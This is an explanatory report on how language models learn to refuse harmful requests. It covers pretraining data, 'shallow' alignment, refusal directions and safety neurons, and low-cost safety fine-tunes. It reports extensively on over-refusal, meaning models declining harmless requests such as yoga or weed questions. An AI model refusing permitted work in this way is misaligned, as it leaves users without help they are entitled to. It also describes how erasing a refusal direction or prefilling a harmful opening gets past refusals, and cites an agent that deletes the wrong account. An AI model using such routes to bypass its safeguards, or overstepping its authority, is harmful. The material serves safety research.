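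The stage may be more similar to instruction tuning than its name implies. Much of its data consists of requests and answers in the model's chat format, including refusals. Scores on general tasks also rose sharply, from 29.8 to 58.6 for the 1.7B model, as expected if the base model was learning to answer questions.

Timing does seem to matter somewhat, though. When Zhao and colleagues used the reasoning examples for ordinary instruction tuning of the 4B model, the attack success rate was 22.8%, the same as with their standard instruction-tuning data. When they used the examples for mid-training, the rate was 7.5%. Mid-training computes the loss on every token, including the request, whereas instruction tuning normally counts only the answer. This may explain part of the gap. If so, a developer could get some of the benefit by changing the loss instead of adding a stage.

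### The last text before instruction tuning

Lu and colleagues tested whether the end of pretraining has a special influence. They made six copies of their partly pretrained OLMo 2 model and trained each on a different set of 500 million tokens. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text consisting of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All six then went through the same instruction tuning and DPO.

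After instruction tuning, the web and safety copies differed by about one point in refusals, instruction following and general ability, so a developer testing them at that stage would have had no reason to prefer either. After DPO, refusals fell by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. The gap was wider in the arithmetic experiment, where the web copy lost 16.9 points and the safety copy 6.1.

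The safety text gave more protection when it came last. Lu and colleagues trained one copy on filtered web text followed by safety text, and it lost 2.6 points on AdvBench. A copy trained on the same material in reverse order lost 12.7 points. Another copy, trained on principles and discussions of how AI models should behave, gained little protection, even though its training material contained more explicit refusals than the safety copy's.

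Much of the protection the safety copy kept was a general tendency to refuse. It also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier for harmful content found at most a weak difference between its answers and the web copy's. The protection may be hard to scale up.

The effect also shrank when the model had already been pretrained on more data. The same 500 million tokens protected about 9.1 points of refusals after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 3.0 points after 504 billion and 0.5 points after 4 trillion. If the effect depends on the safety text's share of the data, a developer would need about 40 billion tokens of it to make up 1% of a 4-trillion-token run. That is a lot of text, but it is feasible, since Maini and colleagues produced 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text.

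### How much two runs of the same recipe differ

Most comparisons of stages rely on one training run, but repeating the same training can produce a model that behaves differently. Chang and colleagues measured this variation with 150 models of one billion parameters. They started with base models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, and gave each base model the same instruction tuning and DPO twice, changing only the order of the examples. They then tested how often each model failed to refuse about 3,200 disguised harmful requests.

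The pretraining data explained about 49% of the variation in how often the models failed, the particular pretraining run about 32%, and the order of the post-training examples about 19%. The margins of error are wide, and the true share for pretraining data could be anywhere from 12% to 70%. Every model had the same safety data in post-training, so these figures describe only the variation that remains after safety training and don't show that pretraining matters more than post-training.

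Models from separate pretraining runs also tended to fail on different requests, even when their data was identical, while two copies that shared a pretraining run failed on nearly the same ones. A developer who repeats pretraining therefore needs to test the new model from scratch, because its weak points may differ from the old model's.

The Olmo 3 checkpoints within each branch share one pretraining run, so differences between pretraining runs cannot explain the changes from stage to stage. The order of the post-training examples could explain some of the smaller changes. It is very unlikely to explain the fall of around 30 points at instruction tuning, but the one-point rise on AILuminate during the Instruct model's reinforcement learning might not appear if that stage were repeated.

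## What changes inside a model when it is trained to be safe?

The Manacá team used only about 3,500 examples to teach its model to refuse harmful requests. Training on so few examples can't have taught the model much about poisons or fraud. It more likely changed what the model does with knowledge it already had. Researchers have looked for that change in the probabilities of an answer's tokens and in the numbers that pass between a network's layers, and have mostly found it small.

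### The opening words of a refusal

When someone asks Llama-2-7B-Chat how to break into a house, it replies "I cannot fulfill your request" and continues refusing for about 300 tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent the model 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

They then took base models with no safety training and made each answer start with a refusal phrase. Starting with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the unsafe rate from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama 2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma 7B base model. The base models had learned in pretraining how a text that opens with a refusal tends to continue.

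An invented example shows how much the opening can decide. Suppose a model has two ways to begin its answer to the burglary request, and training changes only how often it picks each one:

| Opening | Chance that the rest is harmful | How often, before training | How often, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| "I cannot" | 2% | 10% | 99% |

The unsafe rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 81%, before training and 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 3%, afterwards. The model is still just as likely to finish a harmful answer once it has started one.

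Real models come close to this pattern. Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model at every token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, which they call shallow safety alignment. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give harmful help 42% of the time, rising to 57% when given 40 tokens.

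### Why training concentrates on the opening

In instruction tuning, the push on the network's raw score for a target token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If a base model gives the "I" of "I cannot" a probability of 0.02 and a word late in the refusal 0.95, the push is 0.98 for the "I" and only 0.05 for the later word. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, use this to prove that both instruction tuning and DPO mostly change the probabilities of early tokens, provided the base model is nearly certain of the later ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a similar explanation.

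Base models are less certain than the proof assumes. Lyu and colleagues tested two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests and found that the probability of the next token rose steeply after the opening but levelled off at roughly 0.5. A token at that probability still gets about half the maximum push from training, so their argument probably explains only part of the concentration.

The training data is another likely cause. Qi and colleagues point out that people writing example answers don't start to explain how to commit a burglary and then switch to a refusal. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so the reward model has almost no harmful text to penalise later in the answer.

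### Training that reaches past the opening

To supply the missing examples, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before switching to a refusal. They also included the model's own answers to ordinary requests to keep it useful. After this training, the model continued a harmful opening of five tokens 2.8% of the time and one of 40 tokens 4.5% of the time. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The gain is large for 256 examples, though the model had already gone through all of Meta's training.

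Later methods have the model assess a request before it answers. *AlphaAlign* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward explicit reasoning about safety, because models trained without such reasoning tend to memorise patterns that trigger a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and then a decision. The trained and untrained versions differ throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, and less afterwards. Changing the decision by hand also changed the safety of the reply, so the assessment does affect what follows.

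The safety judgements that Li and colleagues inserted into pretraining text cover the whole answer. The training text stops after any passage labelled unsafe, which trains the model to stop partway through an answer. During instruction tuning, the researchers also put a judgement of the request at the start of each answer and another judgement after each segment.

### A direction for refusal

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. One can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a consistent difference between two kinds of text as a direction in that space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

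refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

If activations had only two dimensions and averaged (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, subtracting the second average from the first would give the direction (2, 0). Adding this direction to the activations for a harmless request makes them resemble those for a harmful one. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction made models stop refusing most harmful requests while keeping nearly all their other abilities. This worked in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, some aligned by fine-tuning alone and others by preference training.

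Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime, asking for missing information or saying that a task is beyond the model. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased the refusal. With the safety direction erased, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that called for a refusal for some other reason.

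A model also seems to represent the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which a model did not refuse some disguised requests even though its activations still marked them as harmful. The failure in these cases was in the link between recognising harm and refusing.

### How the direction forms during training

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, looked for the refusal direction in the released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. The base model rarely refused, and erasing the direction made almost no difference. After instruction tuning, the direction began to affect refusals. Erasing it had a much larger effect after DPO and verifiable-reward RL, though the direction itself hardly changed. This fits a process in which instruction tuning introduces refusals and later stages adjust their use, though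 the stages also differ in their data.

Labunets traces the single direction back to the repetitive openings of refusals. Suppose we count the effective number of directions in which the first words of the training refusals pull the model:

effective number = 1 ÷ share of refusals that begin with the commonest first word

The effective number of first words is 1 if every refusal begins with "I" and 16 if 16 first words are equally common. Labunets fine-tuned versions of the finished OLMo model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between one and 16 different first words, and compared them once each refused about 60% of the questions. The more varied the first words, the less the refusals depended on any one direction. With 40 prompts and one small model, this is only a hint, but developers could test it easily by rewording their refusals.

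### A small share of the neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, asked how many neurons account for the effect of safety training. They instruction-tuned three models of about seven billion parameters on general conversations, then applied DPO with preference pairs about harmlessness. They ranked the neurons by how much their activations had changed during DPO, and copied the activations of the top 20,000, or 3% to 6% of all neurons, from the DPO model into the instruction-tuned one at every token. This reproduced over 90% of the safety that DPO had added. Copying the activations of 20,000 random neurons had no effect.

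The researchers had not used HarmBench to choose the neurons, and their scores on it imply a recovery of 71% to 82%. The neurons that mattered for safety overlapped heavily with those that mattered for helpfulness. The two kinds of training pushed the shared neurons towards different activations, which may be one source of the alignment tax.

The 5% figure makes the experiment look like stronger evidence than it is that training has to change very little. The researchers used a light form of DPO that could only rescale neurons, so any change had to appear in the neurons. The copied activations also came from the full DPO model, so they reflected whatever its other neurons had computed up to that point.

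### Refusal in base models

If pretraining already supplies most of what refusal needs, models should show some of it before any safety training. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B refused 48%, 35% and 16% of a set of harmful requests. In each model, an automated search found a refusal circuit, a group of connected neurons making up less than 1% of the total. The model refused every harmful request when only these neurons were switched on, and none without them. This test covered only harmful requests, so a circuit that made the model refuse every request would have scored the same.

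Yu and colleagues then instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B on refusals and repeated the search at about 20 checkpoints, each time starting from the previous circuit. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% to 78%, and the later circuits shared about 60% of their neurons with the base model's circuit. But independent searches of the same checkpoint found circuits that overlapped by only 26%. A model therefore seems to have many groups of neurons that can produce a refusal, and it is hard to tell how much of the change came from training rather than from the search.

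They did not track the circuit through DPO, but did test whether DPO and instruction tuning still work when they may change only the circuit found in the base model. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

| Training | Attack success rate, HarmBench | Attack success rate, unsafe XSTest requests | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 64.5% | 0.8% |
| Instruction tuning, ordinary LoRA | 17.0% | 50.5% | 18.8% |
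| Instruction tuning, circuit only | 5.7% | 62.0% | 1.6% |
| DPO, ordinary LoRA | 17.0% | 53.0% | 2.8% |
| DPO, circuit only | 0.6% | 48.5% | 3.2% |

On HarmBench, changing only the circuit worked better than ordinary LoRA, though not in every model. After instruction tuning, however, the model with only its circuit changed fulfilled nearly as many of XSTest's unsafe requests as the untrained model, so training on one kind of harmful request barely carried over to another. Qwen was an exception on HarmBench, where instruction tuning with ordinary LoRA reached 0.6%, compared with 6.9% for the circuit alone. Under DPO, changing an equally large random set of neurons worked as well as changing the circuit in Qwen, and it brought Llama down to 6.9%.

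### A choice between helping and refusing

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, proposed a theory that would connect these results. A base model can already carry out a harmful request. They think safety training teaches it to sort requests into those to fulfil and those to refuse, and gives it a few stock refusals. This is far simpler than learning to write or reason, so it should need few examples and few neurons.

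Li and Kim's evidence comes partly from comparing a model's internal state on a harmful request with its states when the answer has already begun, either helpfully or with a refusal. In safety-trained models, the state on the harmful request is closer to the refusal state. Li and Kim accept that this result is necessary for their hypothesis but doesn't prove it. They also found that 1.3% to 1.4% of a model's units were critical only for safety, and that freezing such units during later training helped the model stay safe.

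In the original hypothesis, the model chooses only once, at the start of its answer, which would leave it exposed in the way Qi and colleagues describe. Li and Kim have since extended the hypothesis so that a robustly safe model chooses again at every step of its answer. In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (2025), they argue that safety is shallow because developers expect a model to learn the sorting task implicitly from examples of refusals. Li and Kim therefore train the model on that task explicitly.

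### Does a small change make the full pipeline unnecessary?

A safe model has to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, which is harder than just producing refusals. Adding the refusal direction, for example, makes a model refuse questions about yoga as well as burglary. So even if safety training changes only a few tokens, one direction or 1% of the neurons, it doesn't follow that a developer could skip most of the pipeline.

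*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) shows how badly a short training run can do at this. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on 16,000 ordinary requests and 4,000 safety-related ones, either with plain answers or with reasoning that explained why a request was safe or harmful. They also trained each model with ORPO on about 11,000 safety prompts, each paired with a better and a worse answer.

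| Model and training | Attack success rate, StrongReject | Attack success rate, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| Plain answers | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Answers with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Plain answers | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Answers with reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
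| ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |

After tuning on plain answers, Llama refused well over half of XSTest's harmless requests, yet still complied with nearly half of the disguised harmful ones in WildJailbreak. Adding reasoning to the answers almost eliminated over-refusal in Gemma, but not in Llama. Internally, the refusal directions from plain tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from tuning with reasoning, in all three models. ORPO's lower attack success rates are harder to interpret, because it used different examples as well as a different loss.

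Many of these findings also come from models that had already had long training. Arditi and colleagues studied finished chat models, and Qi and colleagues used 256 examples to deepen refusals that a model had already learned from Meta's training. Models that behave similarly can also differ in ways that matter later, as Lu and colleagues found when they compared six model copies before and after DPO.

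Refusal is only one part of safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that some refusal behaviour sits in identifiable components, but argues that this does not make safety as a whole a filter added at the end. OpenAI's safe completions, for instance, depend on the content of the whole answer, not just its opening words. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that scoring AI agents on whether they refuse or comply does not measure whether they stayed within the authority their users gave them. For example, an agent may delete the wrong account while complying with a harmless request.

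Most of this research used open models with one to nine billion parameters, and the largest model Arditi and colleagues tested had 72 billion. Nobody has published comparable measurements for the much larger models now produced by specialist training and distillation, so it is unknown whether their safety depends on equally small changes.

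## How much safety does a small later fine-tune add?

If refusing takes only a small change inside a model, a small amount of extra training might be enough to make a model refuse. Several research groups have tried this on finished models, sometimes for a few dollars. Because the groups used different test prompts and judges, the most useful measure is how much each model's results changed after the extra training.

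### A few hundred safety examples in 2023

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) instruction-tuned three open base models, including the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA, on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful request, taken from a public collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot, with a safe answer written by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. The safety examples were part of the models' initial instruction tuning rather than a separate fine-tune afterwards, but later methods use similarly small safety datasets.

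Without any safety examples, the LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Its answers became less harmful with just 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a substantial improvement. Scores on standard tests of reading and common sense hardly changed.

With 2,000 safety examples, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about killing weeds. Safety examples that phrased harmful requests as questions ("How do I break into a house?") gave less protection against commands to write a burglary guide than examples that phrased them as commands.

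### DPO on finished Llama and Qwen models

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, started with four released chat models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B. The models' developers had already applied instruction tuning and DPO to all four.

The researchers collected 2,949 harmful requests and rewrote them in 20 attack styles. They ran each model on the training portion, kept the prompts that produced an unsafe answer, and paired each unsafe answer with a safe one from an unrelated model, either Mistral 7B or Phi 3 Small. Each model got its own set of 2,153 to 6,410 preference pairs. Every pair contrasts a safe answer with a harmful one, which avoids the problem that Razin and colleagues found with pairs of two refusals.

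The test prompts covered topics and attack styles that were absent from training. Training on the full set of pairs lowered the models' attack success rates by 10 to 30 points. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in Qwen 7B, which improved steadily as the data grew. The number of pairs mattered more than the variety of topics or attacks.

The larger models were clearly safer before this training, but during it the model family mattered more than size. After 1,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than Qwen 2.5 72B, which is nine times as large. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found nothing in the developers' technical reports to explain the difference. Both families were pretrained on similar amounts of text.

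Over-refusal also varied between models. Llama 3.1 70B became the safest of the four, but its refusals of harmless requests rose sharply after 2,000 pairs and passed 20% near 4,000. The other three models' rates stayed roughly level. In later tests with much larger training sets, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of a large set of harmless requests and 70% of a harder subset after training on 50,000 examples, while Qwen 72B's rate stayed stable even with 100,000. Llama models seem to learn refusals easily, so they are quick to improve but also easy to overtrain.

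The judge, Llama Guard 3, agreed with human raters on 78% of answers, and the raters agreed with each other on 75%. Judge error is unlikely to explain a 30-point fall, but it makes small differences less reliable.

### What a $3 training run leaves out

The longest of the main training runs took 1.6 hours of H100 time for the smaller models and 10.2 hours for the larger ones. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues put the rental cost at about $3 and $20 respectively. A complete run on an eight-billion-parameter model therefore costs less than one human comparison at the low end of Lambert's price range.

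Those prices cover only the chips used for training. The larger models also needed 64 chips at once to have enough memory. The project's 270 training runs took about 45 hours of running time, while the safety tests took 1,029 hours, 23 times as long. Five of the researchers also labelled answers by hand to check the judge. A team that copies the recipe can skip most of these experiments, but it still has to test its own model for over-refusal, because the right amount of data differed so much between Llama and Qwen.

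### How LoRA reduces the number of weights to train

A layer's weights form a matrix, W, with d rows and k columns, so ordinary fine-tuning adjusts d × k numbers. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + (α ÷ r) BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training adjusts only these two matrices, which contain r × (d + k) numbers in total. The developer chooses the rank, r, and the scaling factor, α. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can have. With a rank of 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. If B contains 1 and 2 and A contains 3 and 4, the product has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), and the second row is twice the first.

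For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the numbers are:

| Training | Numbers to train | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 32,768 | 0.20% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |

Bianchi and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with a rank of 4. This mostly saves memory, since the model still has to process every training example in full.

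### LoRA and the safety tax

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested whether LoRA could avoid the loss of reasoning ability known as the safety tax. They fine-tuned three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal, the dataset that badly damaged reasoning in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning all the weights made the models safer but worse at mathematics, science and coding. Rank-1 LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level, with slight losses in a few cases.

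Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that ordinary fine-tuning changes far more than it needs to. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the weight changes covered between 40 and 100 directions in most layers, by one measure. If refusal depends on only one or a few directions, as Arditi and colleagues found, most of those changes could be disturbing the model's reasoning without adding any safety.

They also analysed a simplified model in which both the old ability and the new safety task are linear. Once the LoRA rank is high enough to learn the safety task, the damage to the old ability is at most roughly

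(LoRA rank − rank the safety task needs) ÷ intrinsic dimension of the old ability

Here a damage of 1 means losing the old ability completely, and the intrinsic dimension measures how many directions the ability is spread across. Suppose the safety task needs rank 1 and a developer uses rank 3. The limit on damage is then 2% if the old ability is spread over 100 dimensions, and 50% if it is spread over four.

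The theory predicts that LoRA should protect a complex ability such as reasoning better than a simple one. LoRA did not give a good trade-off between safety and instruction following on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, and Sun and colleagues found that LoRA safety training left Llama 3.1 8B very poor at following instructions. These results fit the theory if following instructions is simpler than reasoning, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman only assume that it is. The small model could also have done badly for other reasons.

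A developer could make the change even smaller. In the 14-billion-parameter model, applying rank-1 LoRA to one kind of matrix in 16 of the 48 layers worked nearly as well as applying LoRA throughout the network, provided the 16 layers were in the middle.

These tests include neither attacks designed to get round refusals nor harmless requests. Over-refusal is a particular concern with the DirectRefusal dataset. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on four reasoning models. The versions trained on DirectRefusal wrongly refused 32% to 50% of XSTest's harmless requests, up from about 1%. It is unknown whether LoRA avoids this, so the LoRA paper's title overstates the evidence.

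### STAR-1: a thousand examples of reasoning about safety

STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 examples, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose answers include reasoning about safety. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) used it with the settings its developers recommend, five passes through the data in batches of 256, which amounts to only about 20 weight updates.

Several groups have tried STAR-1 on the seven-billion-parameter reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with very different results. STAR-1's developers, as quoted by Latif and colleagues, reported a rise in the average safety rate from 45.4% to 93.3% across four test sets. Jia and colleagues measured a rise in the safety score from 0.37 to 0.76 (1 is best) on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the share of harmful answers fell from 63.6% to 47.9% on StrongReject, but only from 57.0% to 53.0% on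 HarmBench.

The test prompts, judges and training settings could all have contributed to these differences. Taken alone, the first result suggests that STAR-1 solves most of the problem, while the HarmBench result suggests that it barely helps.

Jia and colleagues also found that the benefit depends on the starting model. STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by 0.39 but that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview by only 0.02. Granite's higher starting safety can't fully explain the difference, because the DeepSeek model ended up safer than Granite. The DeepSeek model also assigned higher probabilities to the STAR-1 text than Granite did. This fits the idea that the examples, which DeepSeek-R1 produced, suit models derived from it.

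### Reinforcement learning on the same requests

Jia and colleagues then used STAR-1's requests for reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, REINFORCE++, resembles PPO but has no value model, and the rewards come from an existing general-purpose reward model. The table compares this method with instruction tuning on STAR-1 and on SafeChain, the long-reasoning dataset that Huang and colleagues also used. Higher scores are better in every column.

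| Model and training | AttaQ (safety) | AIR-Bench (safety) | GPQA (science) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, before | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| Instruction tuning, SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 42.6 |
| Instruction tuning, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
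| Instruction tuning, SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0 | 67.6 |
| Instruction tuning, STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 |

Jia and colleagues found that the effect of instruction tuning on safety ranged from a large gain to a large loss, whereas reinforcement learning made both models safer and mostly preserved their reasoning. But they tried several datasets for instruction tuning and only one set of requests for reinforcement learning, taken from STAR-1, which was also the best source for instruction tuning. Compared with instruction tuning on STAR-1, the advantage of reinforcement learning is only 0.02 to 0.03 on AttaQ and 0.07 on AIR-Bench.

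AIR-Bench also scores models by how often they refuse, so part of that lead may be over-refusal, which Jia and colleagues did not test.

### When GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers

Later results from Chen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is less steady. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, and in their preliminary experiment half of the groups contained only unsafe answers. GRPO often includes a term that rewards variety, and without a safety signal that term can spread probability over more kinds of unsafe answer. Chen and colleagues observed unsafe answers becoming more diverse as training went on.

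Their alternative, Beacon, adds an instruction-tuning loss on a safe reference answer for each harmful request, so the model can learn even when all its own answers are unsafe. It also drops the quarter of answers that contribute least to the comparison within groups. For harmless requests, Beacon rewards usefulness and honesty as well as safety, and applies a KL penalty.

The next table gives an average of four rates: harmful answers on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, and over-refusal on XSTest. Lower is better.

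| Starting model | Before | STAR-1 | GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 20.4% | 24.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 15.4% | 15.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.7% | 38.0% | 24.7% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 39.1% | 13.6% | 16.1% | 6.3% |

Plain GRPO made Qwen3-4B less safe on average because its harmful-answer rate on StrongReject rose from 8.3% to 32.0%, although the rates on HarmBench and WildJailbreak fell. It reduced harmful answers in the DeepSeek 8B model but raised over-refusal from 0.4% to 25.6%. Beacon kept over-refusal at or below 1.2% in all four models, and average reasoning scores improved slightly.

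Beacon's gains come only partly from reinforcement learning. Its training data and safe reference answers come from ThinkSafe, an instruction-tuning method in which the model generates its own safety examples. ThinkSafe alone lowered Qwen3-8B's average to 4.5%, compared with 15.5% for GRPO, but lowered the DeepSeek 7B model's average only to 29.5%. Instruction tuning seems to work much better for some models, though not all, when the examples are close to what the model would naturally write.

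A developer can also automate the choice of method. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack a model, run small trials of several training recipes on the successful attacks, and then develop the best recipes at full scale. Across four models, this reduced the average success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, from 86.0% to 31.5%. The repeated attacks and trials make this much more work than a single fine-tune.

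### ESPG: changing the weights at random and keeping what works

Latif and colleagues tried a method that does without gradients. They applied it to VibeThinker-3B, which had become less safe than its parent model, Qwen2.5-3B. The method, ESPG, uses evolution strategies, which test random changes to a model and move it towards the changes that score well. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program makes 30 copies of the model and adds a small random number to every weight in each copy.
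2. Each copy answers ten requests, drawn from a set of 15 harmful and 15 harmless ones.
3. Claude Opus 4.8 grades the answers, and the program calculates an average reward for each copy.
4. The program combines the random changes, giving positive weight to copies with above-average rewards and negative weight to the others. It moves the model a small distance in the resulting direction.
5. It pulls every weight slightly back towards its original value.

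Suppose one copy adds 0.001 to a single weight and gets a reward of 0.8, and another subtracts 0.001 and gets 0.6. The program then increases the weight a little. With billions of weights and only 30 copies, each step gives a very rough estimate of the best direction, so the method needs many answers.

The full update is

new weights = θ + αĝ − αλ(θ − θ₀)

where θ stands for the current weights, θ₀ for the original ones and ĝ for the combined direction. Latif and colleagues set α to 0.0005 and λ to 10, so each step removes 0.5% of the distance that the weights have moved from the original.

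The model earns a reward for answering a harmless request helpfully. For a harmful request, the final answer determines 75% of the reward and the reasoning trace 25%, and a missing answer earns nothing. A model that refuses in its answer but gives partial help in its reasoning might score 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875.

During training, Latif and colleagues put a safety instruction before each request. Without it, every copy might answer a difficult request unsafely, leaving no difference to learn from, much as in GRPO. They removed it for the final test because users of an open model may not include one.

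ESPG lowered the unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9%, measured on eight sampled answers to each of 200 harmful requests. The rate covers the reasoning as well as the answer. Qwen2.5-3B scored 10.5%, so ESPG roughly reversed the safety loss. The model's mathematics score fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem in 200. The pull towards the original weights was important, because the same training without it lowered the unsafe rate only to 13.8%, a drop that could be due to chance.

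GRPO left the unsafe rate almost unchanged at 15.2% and lowered the mathematics score to 88.0%. It used a different set of 1,000 requests and generated far fewer answers, so this comparison can't establish which algorithm is better.

### Is ESPG cheap?

ESPG needs little data and, in principle, little memory. A copy of VibeThinker-3B takes about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while ordinary training takes about 49 gigabytes at 16 bytes per weight. Latif and colleagues ran several copies at once on eight 80-gigabyte chips, so they did not test it on small hardware.

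The count of 30 requests also understates the work involved. Over 300 steps, the model generated 90,000 answers, or about 3,000 per request, while the GRPO run generated 19,200. Generating the 90,000 answers took an estimated 3.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, around a thousandth of the computing for InstructGPT's instruction tuning. That estimate excludes the judge, and Latif and colleagues have no record of what it cost. Harmful requests need separate grades for the reasoning and the answer, so the run probably made around 135,000 calls to the judge. At an assumed one cent per call, grading would cost $1,350, hundreds of times the price of the small DPO runs.

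The 5.5-point safety improvement is promising, but it comes from a single training run of one small model, and another run could give a noticeably different result. The 200 test requests were not in the training data, but the researchers had used them to check earlier versions of the method. The same Claude model graded both training and test answers, so VibeThinker may have learned some of what that model scores highly. The researchers also did not adequately test for over-refusal.

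### A safety patch without training

Open chat models often become less safe when someone fine-tunes them for coding or another task. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, address this with a patch that requires no training. They find a safety direction in the original chat model and strengthen it in the fine-tuned version.

They find the direction from average activations, much as Arditi and colleagues did, and in one of their main versions they find a separate direction for each layer. If v is the direction, scaled to a length of one, the patch changes a weight matrix by

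ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

This strengthens the part of the layer's output that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. If the output is (2, 5), v is (1, 0) and λ is 0.2, the new output is (2.4, 5). The change has rank 1, so a developer can store it as a LoRA adapter and remove it later.

Finding the direction in a model with one to two billion parameters takes one to two minutes on a single older chip, using about 6,000 prompts. The same patch works on any fine-tuned version of that chat model.

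Han and Takahashi tested eight public variants of Llama 3.2 1B, including the base model. On average, the variants scored 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's chat model. The patch raised their safety scores by about 8.5 points, more than making up the loss, with little change in over-refusal or general ability. The overall gap is an average across safety, misuse for cyberattacks, over-refusal and general ability. The patch recovered only about 55% of it because the variants had also lost general ability.

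The results for four variants of Qwen3-1.7B were less favourable. Their average safety score had not fallen, and their main problem was refusing too many harmless requests. The patch still raised the overall average, but safety gains traded off more sharply against over-refusal and general ability.

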